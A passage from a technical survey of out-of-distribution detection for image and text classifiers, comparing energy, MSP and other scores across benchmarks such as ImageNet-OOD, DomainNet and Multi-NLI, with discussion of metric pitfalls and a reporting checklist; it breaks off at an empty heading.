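The standard protocol does not test whether a detector accepts a blurred or redrawn image of a known class. **Full-spectrum testing** adds such images to the ID test images. The detector must accept them along with the ordinary ones and still reject new classes.

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three benchmarks of this kind:

- Digits: the network trains on MNIST and must also accept digits from postal mail and house numbers.
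- Objects: it trains on CIFAR-10 and must also accept corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.
- COVID: it trains on chest X-rays from one source and must also accept X-rays from two others. The near-OOD images are CT scans and X-rays of bones.

| Benchmark | Near-OOD FPR95, energy | Near-OOD AUROC, energy | Near-OOD AUROC, MSP | Far-OOD AUROC, energy | Far-OOD AUROC, MSP |
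|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.98 | 31.56 | 36.12 | 54.20 | 54.93 |
| Objects | 82.71 | 65.91 | 71.55 | 67.01 | 72.27 |
| COVID | 69.67 | 45.47 | 21.70 | 53.20 | 29.73 |

The objects benchmark is roughly comparable to the standard protocol in OpenOOD v1.5, which uses the same ID data, the same type of network and nearly the same near-OOD images. Energy's AUROC was 87.58% under the standard protocol, and adding the changed images lowered it to 65.91%. Yang, Zhou and Liu designed these benchmarks to accompany their own detection method, but OpenOOD shows the same pattern on ImageNet-1K, where the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points.

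MSP's AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% when about 50,000 changed images were added to the 45,000 ordinary ones on the ID side. A pooled AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by size, so the AUROC for the changed images alone must have been about 47%. A changed image of a known class was thus slightly more likely to score below an image of a new class than above it.

A weakness of the test is that the result depends on how many changed images the researcher adds. House numbers make up 57% of the ID images in the digits benchmark, so a detector can't accept 95% of the ID images without accepting most of the house numbers, whether or not a network trained on MNIST can read them.

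### Counting the classifier's own errors

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, by Averly and Chao, reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies only 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes, and OpenOOD's full-spectrum test requires a detector to accept all of them. Averly and Chao argue that it is risky to accept every changed image and wasteful to reject them all. Under their **model-specific evaluation**, a detector should therefore accept an input only if the classifier labels it correctly, whether it is an ordinary image, a changed image or an image of a new class. This rule comes from failure detection.

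This also changes the threshold. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 ID images correctly. Under the usual rule, the detector must accept 950 of the 1,000, including at least 150 of the 200 misclassified images. Averly and Chao instead require it to accept 95% of the 800 correctly classified images. Since misclassified images tend to have lower scores, this rule sets a higher threshold. On a ResNet-50, every method they tested then accepted fewer images of new classes. MSP improved the most and matched the more advanced scores.

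In a comparison of MSP, max-logit, energy and two other post-hoc scores on several networks, MSP was best at rejecting misclassified in-distribution images on every network and generally best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on changed images. No score was consistently best at detecting new classes.

For changed images they report the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are classified correctly with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. They find that F1 rises with the classifier's accuracy, but part of this rise follows from the definition of F1. A detector that accepts every image has an F1 of 2a/(1 + a) at accuracy a, which is 0.53 at 36.2% and 0.75 at 60.6%, the accuracy of a more robust network on ImageNet-R. Any comparison between classifiers has to account for this effect.

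### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

AUROC and FPR95 can rank scores differently, as they did on Textures in the 2020 tests. On NINCO, energy had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on 11 of the 26 networks but a higher average AUROC on only five. On one pretrained transformer, energy improved FPR95 from 61.8% to 56.3% but worsened AUROC from 81.1% to 74.9%. A developer who plans to accept about 95% of familiar inputs should give more weight to FPR95, and one who has not yet chosen a threshold should look at both.

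A third common metric, **AUPR**, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of positive inputs that the detector labels positive, and precision is the share of inputs labeled positive that actually are. Precision is therefore the share of flagged inputs that are OOD when OOD is the positive class, and the share of accepted inputs that are ID when ID is the positive class.

The earlier example has ID scores of 9, 7 and 6 and OOD scores of 8 and 5. It shows what changes when the positive class is OOD, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, instead of ID, as in Liu and colleagues' work. The last two columns repeat the calculation with ten copies of each ID input.

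| Metric | ID positive | OOD positive | ID positive, 10 × ID | OOD positive, 10 × ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| FPR95 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| AUPR | 81% | 75% | 97% | 55% |

AUPR depends on which class is treated as positive and on the proportion of ID inputs, even when the detector and its scores stay the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues report AUPR with each class as the positive one, and the two values for MSP on a pretrained transformer are 97.2% and 60.2%. An AUPR therefore means little without the positive class and the numbers of ID and OOD images.

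Yang, Zhou and Liu compute FPR95 with ID as the positive class, but the paper for OpenOOD v1.5, which Yang and Liu also worked on, uses OOD as the positive class. Evaluation software can differ from the paper that describes it, so it helps to run the five scores above through the code before comparing results. An output of 50% means the code counts accepted OOD inputs, and 67% means it counts rejected ID inputs.

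### What an average can hide

Energy's average far-OOD AUROC on the COVID benchmark was 53.20%, which looks like guessing. The four results behind it look quite different:

| OOD data | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35 | 99.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.67 | 45.23 |
| Textures | 87.06 | 34.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.73 | 32.69 |
| Average | 68.70 | 53.20 |

The detector separated handwritten digits from chest X-rays almost perfectly, but with the other three test sets it usually scored the out-of-distribution image as more in-distribution than the X-ray. Replacing one of those three sets with another set of digits would raise the average AUROC to about 70% without any change to the detector.

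A single dataset's average can hide failures in the same way. Energy's average FPR95 on NINCO is 36.9%, but the rate varies widely by class. For example, the detector accepted none of the gramophone images and 97% of the chicken quesadilla images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class, so readers can look up the kinds of input they expect.

### A reporting checklist

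A report on a detector should give enough detail for a reader to tell which of these problems could affect it:

- State what the detector should reject: new classes, the classifier's errors or any change in the input.
- Name the network, its pretraining data and its accuracy on ordinary and changed ID images.
- For each OOD set, give the version, the number of classes and images, and the result of a manual check for known classes.
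- Include at least one OOD set from the same source as the ID data.
- Say which data determined the settings, the training outliers and the choice of network checkpoint, and confirm that none of them came from the test sets.
- Train several networks where possible, and report the spread as well as the mean.
- Report plain MSP and max-logit on the same network.
- Report AUROC and FPR95 for every OOD set, with the worst classes listed by name.
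- State the positive class, and for AUPR also the numbers of ID and OOD images.
- Set the threshold on separate ID data, and report how many ordinary and changed ID images it rejects.
- Report how many of the classifier's errors on known classes the detector accepts.

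## Measured failures on images of new classes

To test whether the energy score detects new classes, researchers have to vary class and appearance separately, because a detector can do well on many test sets by responding to the images' style or source.

### Photographs and drawings in DomainNet

The *Generalized ODIN* experiment with photographs and sketches, mentioned at the start, used DomainNet, a collection that shows 345 classes in several styles. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and treated all the other images as OOD. They compared MSP with versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis score that need no OOD data for tuning. They also included their own method, DeConf-C, in which the network learns to divide its logits by a quantity that depends on the input. The AUROC results, in per cent, were these:

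| OOD images | Classes | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | new | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches | known | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches | new | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics | known | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Infographics | new | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings | known | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings | new | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

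ODIN's AUROC depends far more on style than on class. It rises by 27 points when images of new classes change from photographs to quick drawings, but by only half a point when quick drawings change from known to new classes. MSP depends less on style, and on photographs of new classes it scores at least five points higher than the other three methods. Even so, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, MSP also accepts 84.7% of photographs of new classes.

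The comparison leaves out the energy score. ODIN is the closest substitute, since both scores roughly follow the max-logit. The researchers also split the classes by index number, so some new classes may be closely related to known ones. Accepting an image from a related class is more excusable than accepting one from an unrelated class.

### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to control for both appearance and ambiguous classes. They took their candidates from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-1K classes come. Because ImageNet's makers collected both sets in the same way, new and known classes look alike in style and quality. Yang and colleagues then removed four groups of classes:

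- The ImageNet-1K classes themselves, together with all broader and narrower categories in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes pictures of ice cream, which is a known class.
- Every kind of organism. WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday categories, so "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle although the hierarchy doesn't connect the two.
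- Classes that a coarser version of the classifier would cover, like the cat in the earlier example of dogs and vehicles. WordNet gave them the broadest categories that still keep the known classes apart, and they excluded everything inside those categories.
- Classes that people cannot tell from a known one in a picture. Violas look like violins, and nearly every photograph of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

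Yang and colleagues removed organisms and any class above or below a known one in the class hierarchy, which left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each with 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they looked only at classes that share a direct parent with a known class, as food processors and microwaves share "kitchen appliance". This left 13,831 pairs. They then chose 1,000 classes by hand, which took 20 hours, and further filtering reduced the set to 637 classes with 31,807 images. A final check for mislabelled images took another six hours.

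Because of this procedure, the set has no animals or plants, so results on it don't measure how a detector handles an unknown species. Its classes are also siblings of known classes and fairly close to them in meaning, which makes the test hard regardless of how the images look.

### Energy's lead over MSP disappears

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For comparison, they used OpenImage-O, which contains new classes from a different source. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the networks. Max-Cosine divides the largest logit by the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are.

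| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Max-logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 |
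| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |

On OpenImage-O, energy beats MSP by three points and ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, energy beats MSP by 0.1 points, ASH-B falls slightly behind MSP, and no detector beats MSP by as much as one point. ReAct does far worse than the plain energy score it was meant to improve. This may be because Yang and colleagues used settings from the original papers, and an activation ceiling chosen for one network may not suit twelve others.

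To find the source of the gains on OpenImage-O, the researchers visually inspected the images on which the newer detectors and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B to pictures with text. Texture-like pictures seem to be more common in OpenImage-O. The researchers did not measure these patterns, but the patterns are consistent with ViM and ASH-B losing their leads on ImageNet-OOD.

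Closeness in meaning could also explain part of the result. MSP drops by 4.8 points between the two test sets, so ImageNet-OOD may contain harder classes. Energy drops by 7.7 points, and the difference could come from the classes, the source of the images, or both. Keeping the same new classes and changing the images the detector should accept gives stronger evidence.

### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

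In the column "ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R", the detector should accept renditions of known classes and reject ordinary photographs of new ones. Energy's AUROC is 38.9%, so in about 61% of pairs it gives the rendition of a known class a lower score than the photograph of a new one. Energy reaches 39.9% when sketches of known classes replace ImageNet-R, and 51.5% when corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C do. MSP also fails, though its AUROC is higher in all three comparisons, at 48.0%, 46.4% and 55.5%.

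A natural objection is that classifiers misread many renditions, and a detector that rejects a misread picture does something useful. Yang and colleagues therefore counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly. They set each threshold so that the detector rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, and measured the percentage of correct predictions that it rejected too:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
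|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Max-logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |

Energy rejects two-thirds of the corrupted photographs that the network classifies correctly, close to the 75% of new-class images it rejects. On ordinary photographs, it rejects about as many correctly classified images as MSP does. A developer who tests only on ordinary photographs would see no difference between the two scores until the camera, the weather or the style of the images changed.

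Renditions might lie further from the training photographs than images of new classes do. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance from each ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD image to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on PASS, a separate image collection. They then sorted each set into 100 groups of similar distance and fitted a straight line relating a group's distance to its AUROC.

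Greater distance made detection easier in both sets, but at comparable distances energy still detected renditions better than new classes. At a distance of zero, its fitted lines give about 86% for renditions and 77% for new classes. The confidence intervals for these two values do not overlap, whereas those for MSP do. Greater overall distance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of appearance, however, because the values at zero are extrapolations and features learned without labels capture some content as well as style.

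Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 recognised it with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it above 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP scored it above 95.3% of the new-class images, but energy scored it above only 83.7%, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. The example shows that a score can drop sharply while the prediction stays correct, though one hand-picked photograph cannot show how often this happens.

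### A check with untrained networks

The detectors also respond to image appearance when the network is untrained. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so AUROC should be close to 50% on any test set.

In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, the detectors scored above 50% on severely blurred photographs, ranking them as OOD. They scored below 50% on severely noisy photographs, ranking them as more in-distribution than clean ones. Randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50s showed the same pattern, as did DenseNet-121s with every detector except ViM.

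The chance-level result on ImageNet-OOD supports using the dataset, since it suggests that the images share the low-level properties of ImageNet-1K. The results for blur and noise show that such properties can shift a score even in an untrained network, but they do not show how much of a trained network's failure these properties cause. The untrained networks scored ImageNet-R as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs, while trained networks do the opposite.

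### Where energy's extra points come from

In failure detection on ImageNet-OOD, energy scores 83.1% and MSP 86.9%. When the accepted images are correctly classified renditions from ImageNet-R, the gap grows to almost ten points, 66.4% against 76.1%. Failure detection differs from new-class detection only for known classes that the network gets wrong, so Yang and colleagues treated those images as a separate group and computed AUROC for each pair of groups:

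| Higher score expected for | Lower score expected for | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly classified known classes | new classes | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| misclassified known classes | new classes | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| correctly classified known classes | misclassified known classes | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

The energy score is 1.5 points worse than MSP at separating correctly classified images from images of new classes. It is 7.7 points better at separating misclassified images from new classes, because it gives misclassified images higher scores. These higher scores improve new-class detection, but they also cause the detector to accept more of the classifier's errors.

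The figures also show when energy can be expected to win a new-class benchmark. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct against new) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified against new)

With the values in the table, energy beats MSP when 7.7 · (1 − a) exceeds 1.5 · a, which happens when the accuracy a is below about 84%. Energy leads by 0.8 points at 75% accuracy and trails by 0.6 at 90%. The crossover is only a rough guide, because a more accurate network would also change the values in the table. But it suggests that part of energy's advantage on new classes depends on the classifier making many mistakes.

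### Grading the size of the shift

ImageNet-OOD's classes are siblings of known ones, and a detector might do much better on classes that have less in common with the training data. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of distance directly in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare the line between ID and OOD to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains a heap of sand must lose to stop being a heap. They therefore graded 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K instead of dividing them into ID and OOD.

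Their measure relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write captions that differ only in the object or only in the style, such as a photograph and a sketch of the same thing.
2. Train a rotation of the vectors so that half of the coordinates change with the object and the other half with the style.
3. Apply the rotation to the images. An image's semantic shift is its distance, in the object half, to its tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image. Its covariate shift is the same distance in the style half.
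4. Divide each kind of shift into eight levels, which gives 64 groups.

The separation works reasonably well. CLIP classifies 67.5% of ImageNet-1K images correctly using only the object half of the vector, compared with 70.1% using the full vector and 7.3% using only the style half.

Long and colleagues then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. For most of them, AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. The next table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for each step up in level. The last column uses a second set of images, which they generated with a text-to-image model in 51 styles, some as drastic as paper cut-outs.

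| Detector | Semantic shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, ImageNet-21K | Covariate shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +0.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.64 | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | −1.03 |

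The methods tested do not include plain energy, but they do include ODIN, DICE and ASH, which work from the logits or edit the network before computing them. These three behave much like MSP here. The exceptions are GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the network's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component from the features. Neither improves much as the classes become more remote.

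The 40-point gain overstates how much distance helps. Long and colleagues sorted the images automatically, so the lowest levels include some that a detector would arguably be right to accept, such as an "African bush elephant" when "African elephant" is a known class, or an athlete wearing a T-shirt when "T-shirt" is a known class. When they set aside the levels with the most such cases, MSP's average AUROC rose from 68.0% to 79.5%, which still leaves about one pair in five in the wrong order. MSP scored about the same on Yang and colleagues' hand-cleaned set.

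In that cleaner part of the data, ODIN reached 84.9% and ASH 83.7%. Both beat MSP by more than four points, which no detector did on ImageNet-OOD. Logit size may therefore help detect classes that are far in meaning from the known ones, even if it adds nothing for siblings of known classes.

Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift affects detectors more than covariate shift does. This conflicts less with the ImageNet-OOD results than it seems to, because nearly all their OOD images are meant to show new classes, and the images to accept are always ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs. The test measures how well detectors catch new classes in various styles, but not how often they reject known classes in unusual styles. Long and colleagues also point out that ImageNet-21K images vary little in style. The generated images vary much more, and on them stronger style changes raised AUROC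 for five of the eight detectors. The gain from semantic shift was also smaller on these images, at 2.33 points per level for MSP, or about 16 points from the lowest level to the highest.

### A comparison that favours energy

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* recommends energy and max-logit over other scores because they use the magnitude of the network's features. The researchers tested both kinds of shift with ResNet-50s, averaging five runs. For changed appearance they used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds. For new classes they used held-out ImageNet categories and held-out bird species from CUB, with an easy and a hard set of each. AUROC, in per cent, was as follows:

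| OOD images | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 64.63 | 67.92 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.53 | 86.71 | 87.04 |
| Waterbirds, easy | 81.65 | 81.87 | 82.49 |
| Waterbirds, hard | 75.33 | 75.18 | 74.60 |
| **Average, changed appearance** | 75.54 | 77.92 | 78.05 |
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.16 | 80.28 | 79.76 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.01 | 75.05 | 74.96 |
| New bird species, easy | 88.11 | 88.29 | 88.81 |
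| New bird species, hard | 79.43 | 79.33 | 79.06 |
| **Average, new classes** | 80.68 | 80.74 | 80.65 |

Over all eight tests energy averages 79.35% and MSP 78.11%. The whole of that lead comes from changed appearance, since the averages for new classes differ by 0.03 points. These measurements agree with Yang and colleagues'. In both studies energy reacts more strongly to a painting of a known object than to a photograph of an unknown one. The conclusions differ because the studies disagree about which images a detector should reject:

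| Test | Known class, changed style | New class, familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| *Generalized ODIN* | reject | reject |
| *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* | reject | reject |
| Yang and colleagues, new-class detection | accept | reject |
| Yang and colleagues, failure detection | accept if classified correctly | reject |
| Long and colleagues | not tested | reject |

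Classifiers become less accurate on changed images, which is a sensible reason to reject them. A detector should then reject the images that the classifier gets wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes measuring this with outlier-aware accuracy, the share of inputs for which the detector either accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one, averaged over thresholds. On the ordinary large-scale model, MSP scored 0.661, max-logit 0.658 and energy 0.655. The differences are small, but energy loses its lead under this metric.

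The evidence for energy is better on small datasets. With a ResNet-18 trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other four, energy reached 92.52% and MSP 91.78%. Across four such tests of new classes, energy averaged 90.34% and MSP 88.90%. The known and new images in the CIFAR-10 test come from the same collection, so a difference in image style can't explain the gain.

Energy's results on other datasets were less stable. When the researchers trained the CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, energy's average on six OOD sets from other sources fell from 94.53% to 83.48%, while MSP's fell only to 87.82%. Energy still scored higher than MSP on the held-out classes, with 90.59% against 89.11%.

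Outlier exposure also did worse on the large datasets. On CIFAR-10 it had raised AUROC on the six OOD sets to about 98.6%. With ResNet-50s tested on eight sets of new classes, including car and aircraft models, max-logit averaged 84.05% without outliers. Using scenes from Places as training outliers lowered the average to 80.81%, and using YFCC15M, a broad web collection, lowered it to 71.12%. The closer the training outliers were to the test images in feature space, the better the detector did. When a network is already trained on a thousand varied classes, a developer may struggle to find outliers that resemble the unknown ones.

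### An apple-leaf classifier that accepts cars

Energy-based detection can fail even when unknown inputs look nothing like the training data. In Shah's 2026 experiments with apple leaves, energy barely separated leaves from cars without outlier training. At the threshold that accepts 95% of leaves, the detector accepted 99.5% of the cars (about 8,000 of 8,041), 95.6% of the textures and almost all the flowers.

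Most methods detected cars and flowers about equally well and did best on textures, although Shah had expected cars to be easy and flowers hard. Shah had fine-tuned the network on leaves, starting from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes several kinds of car, but this earlier exposure to cars did not help.

According to Shah's paper, energy without fine-tuning is a meaningful improvement over softmax. The AUROC figures given earlier hardly support this, and a detector that accepts more than 95% of every OOD set is useless as a safeguard, whichever score it uses.

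Shah's results table gives MSP an AUROC of 41.5% on flowers, while the text gives 58%. The two figures add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one of them has the sign of the score reversed. It is therefore unclear whether MSP ranks flowers slightly better or slightly worse than chance, but it is nearly useless for detecting them in either case.

In the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier, energy also failed on ordinary photographs and textures, but the ID images included X-rays from unfamiliar sources, which contributed to the failure. Shah's leaf images all came from one dataset, which Shah split at random, so energy failed on cars without a change in the source of the ID images.

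### Meaning, appearance and learned features

These results make it possible to separate three senses in which a new class can be "far" from the training data.

Distance in meaning is how unrelated the new class is to the training classes, as judged by a person or measured with WordNet or CLIP. Within ImageNet it predicts detection fairly well, as Long and colleagues' graded levels show. It fails badly for the apple-leaf network when the new class is cars, which have almost nothing to do with leaves. It can also mislead within a broad classifier, as the contrast between NINCO's quesadillas and gramophones shows.

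Distance in appearance, which includes differences in style, image quality and low-level statistics, tends to lower the energy score for both known and new classes. It therefore predicts whether an image will be rejected better than whether it should be. But even a large distance doesn't guarantee rejection. In the DomainNet experiment, the researchers also tested the network on images of uniformly random pixels, which look nothing like photographs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, MSP accepted 98% of these images and ODIN almost 95%. When the random pixels came from a Gaussian distribution instead, ODIN separated the images from familiar photographs well, with an AUROC of 95.5%.

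A new input overlaps with learned features to the extent that it activates the network as known classes do. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* traces these activations layer by layer in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Held-out CIFAR-10 classes produce nearly the same activations as known classes in the early layers and begin to differ only later. Images of house numbers produce very different activations in the early layers, but these become more similar towards the end. Because the logits come from the last layer, an obvious difference in the pixels can fade before the detector computes its score.

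Of the three, overlap in the late layers predicts failure best. The same study found that detection got worse as the peak activations of known and new images overlapped more. This is partly true by construction, because energy and max-logit tend to grow with those activations. The overlap is also of limited use for planning, because a developer needs examples of the new class to measure it and could use those examples to measure AUROC directly.

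The energy score can fail even when the features overlap only slightly. Shah measured each flower's distance from its five nearest training leaves in the feature space of the network without outlier training. This distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%, while energy computed from the same network reached 40.4%. The features contained much of the information needed to reject the flowers, but the energy score did not use it.

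## Measured failures on text

A text classifier can use the energy score with the same formula. An encoder turns the sentence into a vector, a last layer computes one logit per class from it, and the score is the log of the logits' summed exponentials. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) derives the corresponding energy this way. A bank's chat assistant might sort messages into **intents** such as "transfer money" and "report a lost card". A question about mortgages is a semantic shift if no intent covers mortgages, while a transfer request written in slang is only a covariate shift.

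A generative language model has no such list of classes. At each position in a text, it computes one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The energy score therefore sums over possible next tokens instead of possible intents. A developer can keep only the logits of tokens that name an intent, or combine the scores of all tokens in the text.

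### What summed token energies measure

Let Sᵢ be the energy score over the vocabulary just before token i, and zᵢ the logit of the token that actually follows. The softmax formula gives −log p(token i | earlier tokens) = Sᵢ − zᵢ. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, add these terms up over a sequence:

−log p(text) = Σᵢ (Sᵢ − zᵢ)

Suppose the energy scores at three positions are 12, 15 and 11, and the logits of the actual tokens are 11, 12 and 10. The differences are 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.67. The **perplexity** of the text is the exponential of this average, about 5.3. Adding 10 to every logit at the second position raises the sum of the energy scores from 38 to 48 but changes none of the probabilities. The sum of the energy scores alone therefore includes an arbitrary constant for each token, like the constant c(x) in a classifier.

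The summed differences do not have this problem, but they grow with the length of the text. Averaging them removes most of that effect and leaves a measure of how predictable the wording is, which is different from whether the text belongs to a known class. For example, an oddly worded request for a transfer can have a higher perplexity than a common question about mortgages.

### Changes of background and changes of meaning

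Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared perplexity with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets, but did not test energy scores. They measured confidence as MSP from RoBERTa, a text encoder, and perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model. They fine-tuned both models on the ID data.

The features of a text can be divided into semantic features, which depend on its label, and background features such as genre, which do not. If the two kinds are independent, the background features cancel out of p(y | x), so an ideal classifier's confidence does not depend on them. The density p(x) depends on both. Perplexity, which is computed from p(x), should therefore respond to a change of genre that maximum softmax probability (MSP) misses.

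The results largely matched this prediction. The table shows AUROC, in per cent, for six of the pairs. Each example in Multi-NLI, SNLI and RTE has two sentences, and the classifier decides how the second relates to the first.

| ID data | OOD data | Main change | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | meaning | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | meaning | 88.8 | 75.4 |
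| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | background | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Multi-NLI | SNLI | background | 56.1 | 75.7 |
| Multi-NLI | RTE | background | 76.5 | 68.0 |

Perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 pairs with a change of background, while MSP did better on both pairs with a change of meaning. Two pairs are weak evidence about new classes, though the direction of the difference agrees with the theory.

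MSP's low AUROC on changed backgrounds is not always a fault. The SST-2 classifier correctly labelled 93.8% of SST-2 film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews, so a perplexity detector with an AUROC of 98.7% would discard mostly correct predictions. MSP's AUROC tended to be higher where the classifier lost more accuracy. On RTE, for example, an SNLI classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 points, and MSP's AUROC was 78.7%.

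Both methods generally failed on eight further sets of **challenge data**, which researchers write or generate to expose a model's weaknesses. Only two of the 16 AUROC values were above 65%. Perplexity reached 98.3% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from fixed templates, and MSP reached 75.8% on pairs that require reasoning about numbers. Classifiers were overconfident because the examples still contained superficial cues that had helped in training.

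Perplexity failed to detect out-of-distribution text that contained repetition. AUROC was 19.6% when the test added "and true is true" five times to a sentence, and 4.5% when the second sentence copied the first but replaced a word with its opposite. Language models assign high probability to repeated words, so GPT-2 gave almost all of these odd pairs lower perplexity than ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

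*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned language model with its likelihood under the same model before fine-tuning. Repetition raises both likelihoods, so their ratio may cancel some of the effect.

### BART on Multi-NLI

Li and colleagues tested energy itself on text, using BART, a language model that others had fine-tuned on Multi-NLI. The classifier labels the relationship between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its accuracy on ID test data was 96.3%. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities.

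| OOD data | MSP | Max-logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| QNLI | 82.6 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 88.3 |

Li and colleagues report in their text that FPR95 is above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, but their table gives lower values for QNLI. Even by the table's figures, the detectors accept more than four out of five QNLI examples as in-distribution. The energy score does worse than MSP on QNLI.

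Detection on SNLI is no better than chance. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, but it consists of image captions, while Multi-NLI covers many genres, including fiction and conversation. A detector meant to flag new classes should therefore accept SNLI examples. Accepting them is a failure only if the detector is meant to flag any shift, or if BART labels them wrongly. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a RoBERTa classifier trained on Multi-NLI lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI.

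QNLI is a stronger example of failure because it changes the task. Each example pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the label depends on whether the sentence answers the question. Arora and colleagues exclude such changes from their study because, they argue, users usually know what a system is for. Li and colleagues interpret both results as showing that a classifier can be certain which known label fits an input from outside its training distribution.

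### New intents on a fine-tuned LLaMA

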